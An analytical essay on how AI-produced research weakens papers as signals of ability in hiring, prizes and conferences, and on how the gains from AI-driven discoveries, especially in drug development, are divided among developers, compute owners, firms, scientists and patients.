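Committees that fill academic jobs or award prizes seldom try to divide credit that finely. They want to know who is good at research, which they can't observe directly, so they look at papers and past awards. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that such signals work only if they take capable people less time or effort than they take everyone else. A hard theorem used to be good evidence of its author's ability, because a weak mathematician couldn't have proved it however long they tried. But Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, estimates that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in mathematics in a few weeks.

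### How a paper stops being informative

Suppose 1,000 people apply for research jobs and 200 of them are strong, meaning they choose problems well and understand their own work. Before AI, 60% of the strong applicants and 5% of the weak ones have an excellent paper. With AI, those shares rise to 95% and 70%. In the last row of the table, the committee also questions each applicant who has an excellent paper for an hour, and 90% of the strong ones and 15% of the weak ones do well.

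| What the committee requires | Strong applicants who pass | Weak applicants who pass | Chance that someone who passes is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper, before AI | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| A paper, with AI | 190 | 560 | 25% |
| A paper and an interview, with AI | 171 | 84 | 67% |

With AI, an excellent paper barely helps the committee identify strong applicants, since it could have guessed a 20% chance that an applicant was strong without reading anything. Counting papers doesn't help much either, because a weak applicant who can produce one excellent paper with a model can probably produce ten. Interviews make up for most of the lost information, but the committee has to interview many more people, because 750 applicants now have an excellent paper, up from 160. The percentages are only illustrative, but a paper becomes weaker evidence of ability whenever the output of strong and weak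 applicants becomes more alike.

Something like this has happened on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short contracts. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on the site. Before chatbots, employers valued letters tailored to the job, and the workers who wrote them tended to do the job well. Once a chatbot could tailor a letter in seconds, the letters predicted little about a worker's performance. Galdin and Silbert estimated that without this signal, employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

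A draft paper of September 2026 by Itai Ashlagi, Ramesh Johari, Jon Kleinberg and a fourth researcher, summarised by the Chinese business site Huxiu, models employers who see noisy applications and can pay to assess some candidates more closely. As applications become less informative, these employers rely more on experience, and people who would suit the job but have no experience lose most. The employers also assess too few people, because they ignore what a job is worth to the person who gets it. A cheap intermediate test can give some newcomers a chance again. The paper is pure theory, so it doesn't show how many people this affects.

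Universities often use the name of a candidate's department as a substitute for experience. If 10% of applicants from an unknown department are strong, then with the percentages above, an excellent paper used to raise a candidate's chance of being strong to 57%. With AI, it raises that chance to only 13%. A candidate from a famous department where 40% of applicants are strong already has a higher chance before the committee reads any of their work.

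### The Millennium Prizes

A prize for a named problem looks safer, because everyone agrees in advance that the problem is hard. The Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded only one of its seven Millennium Prizes, to Grigori Perelman in 2010. He had proved the Poincaré conjecture, about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, in papers he put online in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took about three years to write out the argument in full. Perelman turned the prize down, objecting that the institute should also have honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on, as Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) recounts.

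The Clay Mathematics Institute's board adopted the current rules for its Millennium Prizes in 2018. Nobody can submit a solution to the institute, which expects any plausible one to be "effectively unmissable" (*Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, 2022). The solution must answer the official question completely and appear in a refereed journal of worldwide repute, although the institute can relax the journal requirement if experts advise that the solution is probably right. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the result. If the institute thinks the solution merits a closer look, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. The institute doesn't have to explain its decisions.

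The institute also has to consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights that someone else published earlier. It may mention that person in the prize citation or recommend that they share the award, so it could now recognise someone in Hamilton's position. It may make no award if it cannot settle who deserves the credit.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers thin out, will test these rules. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating that count is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number being counted up to. The square root of a trillion is a million. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released the proof he produced with Claude as about 17 million lines of Lean code. He published no readable paper because written versions ran to more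 than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any such code. Does it compile? Does its formal theorem mean the same as the conjecture that mathematicians write in ordinary language? Does the code really prove that theorem, and does it do so without relying on a bug in Lean? Within a day of Alpöge's release, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library had answered all four. Two programs confirmed that the theorem matched the library's existing statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. These checks establish that the proof is correct, but they don't explain it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is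 true."

Alpöge gave Claude generous credit. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement, in which he says he was combining two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. If the institute finds that the proof depends crucially on that result, it will have to decide whether to credit OpenAI, a rival company.

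In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the proof as "a moment of enormous historic significance" but announced no award. It expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute concedes that it wrote its rules when formal verification was far less developed, but says their principles, correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still hold. It also still sees value in an unhurried evaluation.

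The 2018 rules require general acceptance and don't mention understanding. Mathematicians used to accept a proof by following it, so acceptance implied understanding. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whom Torres cites, thinks they will probably accept this one before anyone understands it. The institute alone interprets its rules, and the December statement suggests that it will wait for understanding anyway. Even if a journal published a paper in early 2027, the institute could not award the prize before 2029.

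Understanding the proof may be most of the remaining work, and the rules offer little to the people who will do it. The institute can share a prize with people whose insights came before a solution, but not with people who explain it afterwards, unless it counts them as solvers. The mathematicians who wrote out Perelman's argument got no share of his prize, which was easier to defend when finding a proof was harder than understanding it.

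OpenAI wrote that it does "not intend to claim the Millennium Prize" for its result on Navier–Stokes, the fluid problem over which it had its priority dispute. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took this as a sign that OpenAI doubted whether a flow with an outside force would qualify. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the official problem, which explicitly allows an outside force. Daily Baltic reports that the company wanted recognition for its models rather than the prize.

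OpenAI's decision may not settle the matter, because the institute doesn't need anyone to claim a prize. The company could block an award more effectively by never sending its proof to a journal. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy the proof followed. The rule covers including earlier authors in an award, which suggests that a solver has to win it first. Still, if the prize exists to honour people, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a better claim than anyone at OpenAI.

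Torres cites a finding by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that OpenAI's Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem holds, because Lean checked it. But a referee who read the paper would be checking a different argument, and Lean's check would not show whether that argument is right.

### A conference asks authors to explain themselves

The Clay institute can wait for years, but a conference has about three months to choose its papers. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, changed its rules for 2027 because its organisers feared a flood of papers their authors couldn't explain. Each person may submit at most five papers, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use language models but should disclose how.

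Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This comes close to meeting Spence's condition, because explaining a proof for half an hour is much harder for someone who doesn't understand it. Watching every video would take the 99 committee members about seven hours each, far less than reading the papers. But an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. They may also mistake nerves or weak English for a lack of understanding.

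Despite the limits, STOC's submissions roughly doubled, from about 800 in each of the two previous years to 1,665 on its public list for 2027. Its organisers had thought 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable guess. There might have been more without the limits, since submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66%. Submissions to ICLR, the machine-learning conference, went from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR says it now allows 20 papers per author, but only one from people who have never published at a major AI conference. As in the hiring model, it can't judge everything, so it relies on experience.

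Departments have the same trouble with job candidates. "I hate that we have to judge theorists," Lance Fortnow wrote in November on *Computational Complexity*, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, though he conceded that departments must (Fortnow and Gasarch 2026). A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, points out that such limits are already common in Europe. German and Dutch funding agencies judge applicants on a few papers they choose themselves, and in Huiberts's experience so do many hiring committees. Under such a limit, candidates gain nothing by producing extra papers just to lengthen a list.

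However, a limit of three papers rewards people who can make many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a famous problem in only 1% of runs, a candidate who can afford 100 runs will probably still have a solution to submit. Testing for understanding matters more than the limit, because it makes each paper informative about the candidate again. The cut-off date also helps with this, since an older paper is better evidence of what its author could do alone. But it favours people who have older papers, and a student who began a doctorate in 2026 has none and depends entirely on the test.

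### What the career data show

Outside mathematics and computing, AI was already changing careers before models could write whole papers. In the largest study, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which of 41.3 million papers had used AI. The papers were published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including biology, chemistry and physics. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a sample labelled by experts. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier, while the range of topics narrowed.

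Hao and colleagues measured breadth by placing each paper in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared samples of papers that did and did not use AI by how much of that space each sample covered. Scientists who followed up the same paper engaged with one another's work 22% less when that paper had used AI. So the use of AI that advanced individual careers seems to have gone with slightly narrower science.

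The study can't show that AI caused the faster careers, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories probably adopted it first and would have done well anyway. Most of the AI in these papers consisted of tools for analysing data, not models that could do the research. The method also misses anyone who used AI without mentioning it in the abstract, and the study left out mathematics and computer science, where models have advanced furthest. The study does show that a committee that counted papers and citations would have heavily favoured AI users, whatever the reason for their success.

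Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied how chatbots affect researchers' output in a 2025 analysis of about two million preprints. They identified authors whose abstracts began to look machine-written, then compared their output with that of similar researchers. Output rose by about a third on arXiv, which hosts mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, and by more than half in biology and social science. Before chatbots, papers in more sophisticated prose were more likely to get through peer review. That relationship reversed among papers with signs of AI writing, so good prose became a misleading sign of quality for editors who relied on it.

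Reviewers are also using AI. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, estimated in 2025 that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. Detection software makes mistakes and Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, but even half that share would mean that thousands of authors received AI-written reviews. AI may sometimes be better than human reviewers at checking work. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems in it.

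### Should understanding count for more than results?

Terence Tao thinks mathematicians should care less about who solves a problem first. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he proposes that they give more weight to "proof digestion", which covers explaining, refereeing and publishing a proof and eventually finding the right version of it. This takes considerable work. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results AI and human proofs rely on. Two AI runs resembled each other nearly twice as much as an AI proof resembled a human one, and the gap was more likely to appear in more complicated proofs.

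Some people already do this work for little reward. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which computing tasks are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks learning the proof with several colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, then gave talks explaining it, according to her husband (Aaronson 2026, *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*). Under the priority rule, she gets no credit for the theorem. But theoretical computer scientists created a prize for exposition this year, the Luca Trevisan Award, and Aaronson was its first winner.

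Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than Tao in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to give people insight, so the Lean code doesn't qualify. But a theorem can be useful to people who don't understand why it is true. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's method also proves. The guarantee now holds, and a programmer can rely on it without reading the proof. Patients likewise wouldn't need to understand why a drug works to benefit from it. If only understood results counted, useful work would go unrecognised until someone had time to study it.

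AI companies, at least, don't need recognition to work on hard theorems. OpenAI spent several million dollars on Navier–Stokes and then waived a $1 million prize, so the prize can't have been its reason. Prize money would probably do more if it paid people to explain proofs, which companies have little reason to do thoroughly. Tao himself sees a limit to this. Models are likely to get better at explanation, and an explanation can be so smooth that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. If committees start counting expository papers, they will soon struggle to pick out human achievement there, as they now do with theorems.

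Hiring is different because a department needs to know what a person will do next. If someone reliably gets good results by directing a model and will have the same model in the new job, those results are a fair guide. A test of unaided understanding could reject a productive researcher. But Kakaes contrasts the months of expert work that Alpöge did using Claude with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Anyone with access to the model could have sent such a prompt, so a department could get the same results with a subscription instead of hiring the sender.

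In Epoch AI's tests, the models were weakest when nobody supplied the question, so departments should probably look hardest at how candidates choose problems. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, wants committees to name in this year's job advertisements the activities they expect to remain valuable, and to weigh them heavily. Candidates could then prepare for what the committee will reward. A department that named problem choice could ask candidates why they picked their problems and what they would try next. The best evidence would still be several years of choices that turned out well, which newcomers don't have.

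## Who captures the gains from AI-driven research?

Prizes and jobs reward researchers, but most of the money from research comes later, when someone sells a product. The company that built the AI model, the owner of the computers, the scientists, and the firm that tests and sells the product can each take a share. Buyers also gain when the product is worth more to them than its price, and in the past they have received nearly all of the gains. AI could change that, though it may only change how the companies divide the small remainder.

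### From a model to a patient

In October 2026 the British drug company GSK agreed to use antibody-design models from Chai Discovery, an American start-up. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026), GSK first ran its own test because it did not believe Chai's published results. GSK picked the disease proteins, Chai's model proposed antibodies that might bind to them, and GSK made and tested these in its own laboratories. For every protein, it found some that worked. Chai has about 40 employees and no drugs of its own. It sells access to its models, and signed up six drug companies in nine months, including Lilly, Pfizer and Novartis. In July investors valued it at $3.8 billion.

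Suppose one of those antibodies becomes a medicine.

| Who | How they get paid | What limits their share |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Fees, and perhaps a royalty on sales | Rival models |
| Owner of the computing power | Rent for chips, or the price of the chips | Other suppliers and new data centres |
| Drug company | The price of the medicine | Competing medicines, insurers and the end of the patent |
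| Scientists | Salaries, bonuses and shares | Employment contracts that give the employer their inventions |
| Patients and insurers | The medicine's value to them, minus its price | High prices until cheaper copies arrive |

GSK has the strongest position in this chain because it could get a different antibody from another company's model, while Chai cannot take one through clinical trials by itself.

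### Why inventors lose to latecomers

The economist David Teece explained this kind of advantage in 1986. A later version of his paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with the British company EMI, whose engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CT scanner. EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. Hospitals needed training, servicing and support for such a complicated machine, and EMI's larger competitors were better at providing them. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, at about the time his employer fell behind.

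Teece first asks how easily competitors can copy an idea. The recipe for Coca-Cola is hard to copy, so its owner can license it or take the time to build the other things the business needs, which Teece calls complementary assets. Anyone can use the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources. When an idea is that easy to copy, owning it earns little, and the profit goes to whoever controls the complementary assets that rivals can't quickly get.

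Some complementary assets matter more than others. Teece calls a running-shoe factory generic because it can make almost anyone's shoes, so its owner has little power over any one designer. An asset is specialised if either it or the invention depends on the other, and cospecialised if each depends on the other. Mazda's rotary engine and its repair shops were cospecialised, because the engine needed special shops and those shops had no other purpose.

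AI makes many ideas easier to find and to imitate, which should move profit towards the owners of trials, factories and sales forces. A general-purpose model is easy to replace as long as several companies sell something about as good. When Chai trains a custom model on a drug company's private data, the model and the data are each worth less without the other, so the two owners have to bargain.

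A model developer would probably capture more of the gains if its model were far better than anyone else's. The model would then be the scarce asset, and drug companies would compete to use it. GSK's head of research technology said the company had looked at every firm designing proteins with AI and was very selective, which suggests that the best supplier can charge more. In ordinary business use, developers face pressure to charge less. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) reported in July that companies were increasingly sending work to cheaper models and asking for clearer returns.

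OpenAI's own figures also suggest that customers have kept most of the benefit of better models. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives the company's computing capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, and its annualised revenue as $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion. Revenue stayed at about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years, although the models improved greatly. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, calls computing power the scarcest resource in AI and believes that more of it would have brought in more revenue.

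If she is right, the owners of computing power can take a large share. The chip designer Nvidia kept about 75% of its revenue as gross profit in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, according to index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*. This advantage may not last, because chips and data centres are generic assets in Teece's sense, and the shortage that makes them profitable also gives others a reason to build more.

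Drug companies also own decades of private experimental results. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) expect that many remaining medical breakthroughs will need new observations as well as better models, unlike parts of mathematics, where a computer can check an answer without new data. They write for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. The foundation is giving more than $125 million for public datasets, including one on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules. Patients and university researchers should benefit. So should anyone who sells models, because good public data make models more useful and reduce the advantage drug companies get from their private records.

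### How little producers have kept

Teece's argument concerns how companies divide the profit from an invention, and William Nordhaus estimated how much profit there was to divide. In 2004 he concluded that producers in the American economy outside farming had kept about 2.2% of the value that innovation created between 1948 and 2001, while nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices. The alchemist fallacy is to forget that gold would become cheap if someone learned to make it. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus extended the estimate to major industries and again found that only a tiny fraction of the value stayed with producers.

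Nordhaus estimated that producers at first keep about 7% of the gain from an innovation as profit above a normal return on their investment. That extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as others catch up, while the gain to society continues. If *a* is the initial share, *d* the yearly rate of shrinkage and *r* the discount rate on future gains, producers keep roughly

*a* × *r*/(*r* + *d*)

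With *r* at 9%, this simplified formula reproduces his result. The other rows of the table are only illustrations of what AI might do.

| Case | Initial share | Yearly shrinkage | Share kept over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's estimate | 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| Rivals with AI catch up faster | 7% | 50% | 1.1% |
| One company has a large lead | 20% | 20% | 6.2% |
| The lead also lasts longer | 20% | 10% | 9.5% |

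AI most directly affects the rate of shrinkage. If competitors can find a substitute in weeks, producers keep less and buyers more. A company whose AI stayed well ahead of its competitors' could keep several times the historical share, but even in the last row, others get more than 90% of the gains.

Nordhaus's figure covers producers as a group. A fee that GSK pays Chai moves money from one producer to another and leaves the total unchanged, unless GSK can raise the price of its medicine. The economy he studied also had no company that supplied research to almost every industry at once. If two or three model developers did that without much competition, each could earn something from thousands of inventions whose makers earned little.

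The estimate is also an average. Tomas Philipson and Anupam Jena calculated in 2006 that drug companies had kept about 5% of the value of the first HIV drugs, which were patented and sold at high prices. Most of the rest went to patients, who lived longer. All these figures count only profit above the normal return on capital, so a company can recover the cost of trials or data centres and still appear to have kept almost nothing.

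### What developers' contracts let them keep

Model developers could claim a share of their customers' discoveries, but OpenAI gives up that claim in its standard terms. Under the business terms dated 1 January 2026, the customer "owns all Output", and OpenAI transfers its rights in that output, "if any", to the customer. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on a site that archives such documents, had recorded no change by late October. Universities get the same ownership under OpenAI's *Education Terms*.

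"If any" matters because there may be no patent right for OpenAI to transfer if no person conceived the invention. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, also warns that other users may receive similar output and that each customer owns only its own. Two drug companies could ask for a molecule that blocks the same protein, get almost the same one, and each own its answer. The first to file a patent application would normally have priority.

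OpenAI's 2025 services agreement forbids customers, with limited exceptions, to use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI. A customer may keep a battery or drug that the model finds but may not use the model's ideas to build a rival to ChatGPT. Models have already outperformed human experts on some AI research tasks, so this restriction covers a valuable part of what they can discover. The January terms also generally limit what a customer can recover from OpenAI to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. A drug company whose unpublished molecule leaked could lose far more than that.

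In January 2026, Friar suggested a different arrangement, writing that as AI moved into drug discovery and other sciences, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." At Davos that month she said OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered", The Information reported. Scientists worried that the company meant to claim their work. Kevin Weil, who then led OpenAI's science work, replied that the company had no such plan for individual users and that Friar meant partnerships with large organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*.

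In February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might sometimes invest in research at the frontier because it would need so much capital, but added, "We're not doing that right now." No such partnerships existed then, according to UNN's *OpenAI plans to invest in AI-driven drug development in exchange for royalties*. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* describes the idea as sharing customers' risk instead of only selling them computing. Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, rejected the version in which biotechnology companies would get free software in exchange for royalties.

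A drug company might refuse to pay royalties to a model developer. As a rough example, suppose a drug sells $500 million a year for ten years, starting ten years from now, and the developer takes 3%. At a 10% discount rate, those royalties are worth about $35 million today if the drug succeeds. About 12% of drugs that enter trials succeed, so the expected value of the royalties is about $4.3 million per drug. A drug company that can rent a comparable model for $100,000 has no reason to give up that much. A small company with no cash might accept the deal, as might one that believed no other model could find the drug. The developer would need many such deals to make a success likely. With 20 drugs in trials, it would have a 92% chance of at least one success, but it would still wait a decade for the money.

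Drug companies pay for success when a partner is hard to replace. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, announced research partnerships with Lilly and Novartis. Lilly paid $45 million at the start and promised up to $1.7 billion more if the research met agreed goals, plus royalties on sales. Companies advertise the maximum, but most drug projects fail before earning much of it. Isomorphic also did the design work itself. According to Wallstreetcn, the established view in the industry is that selling software to drug companies brings in limited revenue and that the large sums come from a stake in the drug. Chai's co-founder Joshua Meier thinks AI now adds so much value that this no longer holds. Chai's valuation shows that investors find this plausible, but it is a bet on future profits.

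Other developers are also selling tools for now. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, will use Anthropic's Claude Science in its research, according to *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 2026). In October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose software helps drug companies coordinate development, to combine it with Rosalind, OpenAI's set of life-science models. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) presents the purchase as part of a race with Anthropic into science. The purchase brings OpenAI closer to trials, the expensive part of drug development, but coordinating trials costs much less than funding them.

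A developer could capture the largest share of the gains by keeping its best model to itself, as OpenAI did when it used an unreleased model on the Navier–Stokes problem. A lead of a few months may not earn much in software sales, since rivals soon offer something similar. But it is long enough to search for molecules and file for patents, which would last 20 years, long after rivals had caught up. The developer would still need someone to pay for trials, and *Amgen v. Sanofi* would stop it from claiming large groups of molecules that it could not teach others to make. It would also lose the fees it could have earned by releasing the model. No developer is publicly known to have tried this with drugs.

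### Patent it or keep it secret?

Patents are only one way to protect an invention. In their 1990s survey of American manufacturers, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh asked nearly 1,500 research laboratories what share of their inventions each method had protected effectively. For new products, the average answer was 53% for being first, 51% for secrecy and 35% for patents. Complementary assets also rated higher than patents, at 46% for owning the right factories and 43% for sales and service. Drug companies gave patents 50%. In their review, *Appropriability strategies to capture value from innovation*, Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel stress combining legal protection with specialised assets, since each affects how much the other is worth.

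A company can often combine patents and secrecy. A drug company has to patent its molecule, but IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) explains that the patent must disclose only how to make the compound, not how the company discovered it. Even companies that use only AI to find drugs usually leave out the details of the discovery. Researchers studying patents on AI-discovered drugs therefore could not identify them from the patents and had to start with companies that advertised themselves as AI drug developers. One such company, Insilico Medicine, has patented parts of its AI platform as well as its drug candidates, according to IPKat's *Insilico Medicine* (2025).

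When a company could either patent an invention, such as a manufacturing recipe, or keep it secret, the better choice depends on how likely the patent is to hold up and how long the secret would last. Suppose the invention earns 1 a year while it is protected, and the company discounts future earnings at 5%. A patent that holds up for 20 years is worth about 12.6. A secret that has a chance *h* of getting out each year is worth 1/(0.05 + *h*), by the same reasoning as for a monopoly that a rival may replace. A patent that fails is worth nothing in this example, because the company has already published the invention.

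| Chance that the patent holds up | Average life the secret needs to be worth as much |
|---|---|
| 100% | 34 years |
| 80% | 20 years |
| 60% | 12 years |
| 40% | 7 years |

A trade secret might leak in its first month, so it must last well over 20 years on average to be worth as much as a patent that is certain to hold up. AI gives companies several reasons to doubt that a patent will hold up. *Emerging Legal Terrain*, by the American law firm Fenwick, notes that courts have not yet decided how much a person must contribute when an AI helps to invent. An invention may also be judged obvious if a skilled person is assumed to have AI. Buyers are likely to offer less for patents because of these doubts, as Atamewan recommends when inventorship is uncertain, and that makes secrecy more attractive.

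Rivals can also use AI to get around a valid patent. Quinn (2026), in *AI and Drug Patents*, uses the term "super-fast followers" for companies that can quickly analyse a published invention and file patents on related candidates. Drug companies worry about them because a patent application becomes public years before regulators approve the drug, which gives rivals time to design around it. In October Quinn had called this problem a "patent disclosure trap". Keeping the molecule secret doesn't solve the problem, because a competitor running a similar model might patent it first.

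Fast following is older than AI, however. Joseph DiMasi and Cherie Paquette found that the first drug of a new kind had the market to itself for a median of 10.2 years in the 1970s but only 1.2 years in the late 1990s. Many of the later drugs must already have been in development when the first was approved, so their makers had not waited to see it succeed. Drug companies kept investing through that change. AI may remove another year or two of chemistry, but a follower's trials take most of the time and money. The threat is greatest to a company that discloses a new biological target, because finding the target was the hard part and followers can use it without repeating that work.

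Secrecy is safer than patenting when a product does not reveal how it was made, but a company that chooses secrecy can seldom patent the process later. In *Celanese v. ITC* (2024), a case about an artificial sweetener, the Federal Circuit held that selling a product for more than a year bars its maker from patenting the secret process used to make it. If someone else independently discovers and patents the process, American law lets the company keep using it only if it had been doing so commercially for at least a year beforehand.

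AI also shortens the life of secrets. Reverse engineering is generally legal, and models are good at reading compiled software and can help chemists interpret measurements of an unknown material. Rediscovery may be a bigger danger. Buyers of a protein made with GPT-5's recipe could not work out the recipe from the protein, but a rival with the same model and a robotic laboratory could find one as good. In the table, halving the expected life of a secret from 14 years to 7 reverses the choice between secrecy and a patent with a 60% chance of holding up. Cheap discovery weakens patents too, so the better choice will depend on the product. Secrecy still works fairly well for a process that takes 36,000 experiments to find, but not for a recipe that a public model suggests in its first few answers.

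OpenAI has mostly chosen secrecy for its own technology. According to WIPO, it held 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, while Alphabet had 1,083 inventions in generative AI alone and Microsoft had 865. OpenAI's filings covered product features such as code generation and text editing, not the design of its models. WIPO takes this as a sign that the company relies on trade secrets and speed. OpenAI started filing late, and some recent applications will not have been published yet, but these factors are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

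Secrecy suits a company that sells answers over the internet, because customers never receive the model and so cannot take it apart. They can still train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. OpenAI's terms forbid attempts to extract its models, but this ban is hard to enforce against a company in another country. A patent would not help much either, since OpenAI would have to prove what a competitor was doing inside the competitor's data centre.

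### What the scientists get

Inventors at companies have typically received a small share of the gains from their inventions. The Japanese company Nichia paid its employee Shuji Nakamura about $200 for the invention that led to bright blue LEDs. He sued, and in 2004 a Tokyo court ordered Nichia to pay him 20 billion yen, then about $190 million. They settled for about $8 million the next year. Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared patents with individual incomes in Finland from 1988 to 2012 and found that inventors received 8% of the private return on their inventions. Firm owners received more than 44%, and other employees received the rest.

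Some laws guarantee inventors a share of the gains. American universities must share royalties from federally funded inventions with the inventors, and German employers must pay employees for inventions that the company takes over. Both rules assume a human inventor. If an AI conceived the invention, employees may have no right to payment and the employer would keep the money, which gives scientists a financial reason to insist that they conceived it. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2025), a law firm's annual outlook, asks whether the present way of allocating credit and economic returns still makes sense if AI is more than a research tool. It also recommends linking each ranking of candidates to explicit scientific criteria, which would create a record that could support a scientist's claim as well as the company's patent.

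Workers who did not invent anything can gain too. Patrick Kline, Neviana Petkova, Heidi Williams and Owen Zidar compared American firms whose valuable patent applications were initially allowed with firms whose applications were initially rejected. Workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar that a patent brought in. The gains went mainly to men and to people in the top half of the pay scale. Those firms needed their researchers to stay. If a firm can rent the same skill from a model developer, its researchers have less bargaining power, and the workers' share could fall.

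Studies of AI invention and pay within firms have reached different results. Dean Alderucci, Lee Branstetter and colleagues first reported that pay had become more unequal within firms that patented AI inventions. Newer work by some of the same researchers, published as *Quantifying the impact of AI invention on productivity*, did not find this. Baviskar, Branstetter and colleagues used language models to identify AI patents among more than seven million American patents granted from 1990 to 2024. They then compared companies with AI patents to similar companies without them, before and after the first AI patent. Productivity rose at the AI-inventing firms. Using census records, they also compared the earnings of workers near the top, middle and bottom of each firm's pay scale, and found "no apparent impact (yet)" on the gaps.

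That result is preliminary and concerns patents on AI technology, mostly for inventions that date from before models could do research. It is weak evidence about a chemist whose company uses a model to find molecules. A pay ratio also leaves out the owners. If productivity rises and every worker's pay stays the same, the ratio doesn't change, even though shareholders have taken all the gain. It also excludes people who lose their jobs and researchers at competing firms that fall behind.

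Baviskar and colleagues identified about 2,000 leading AI scientists and more than 32,000 of their former doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, then traced which public companies employed them. They estimate that employing these people raised a firm's productivity by 7–13%. The study doesn't report how much of that gain went into the researchers' pay, but such people can often leave and take a share of a new company.

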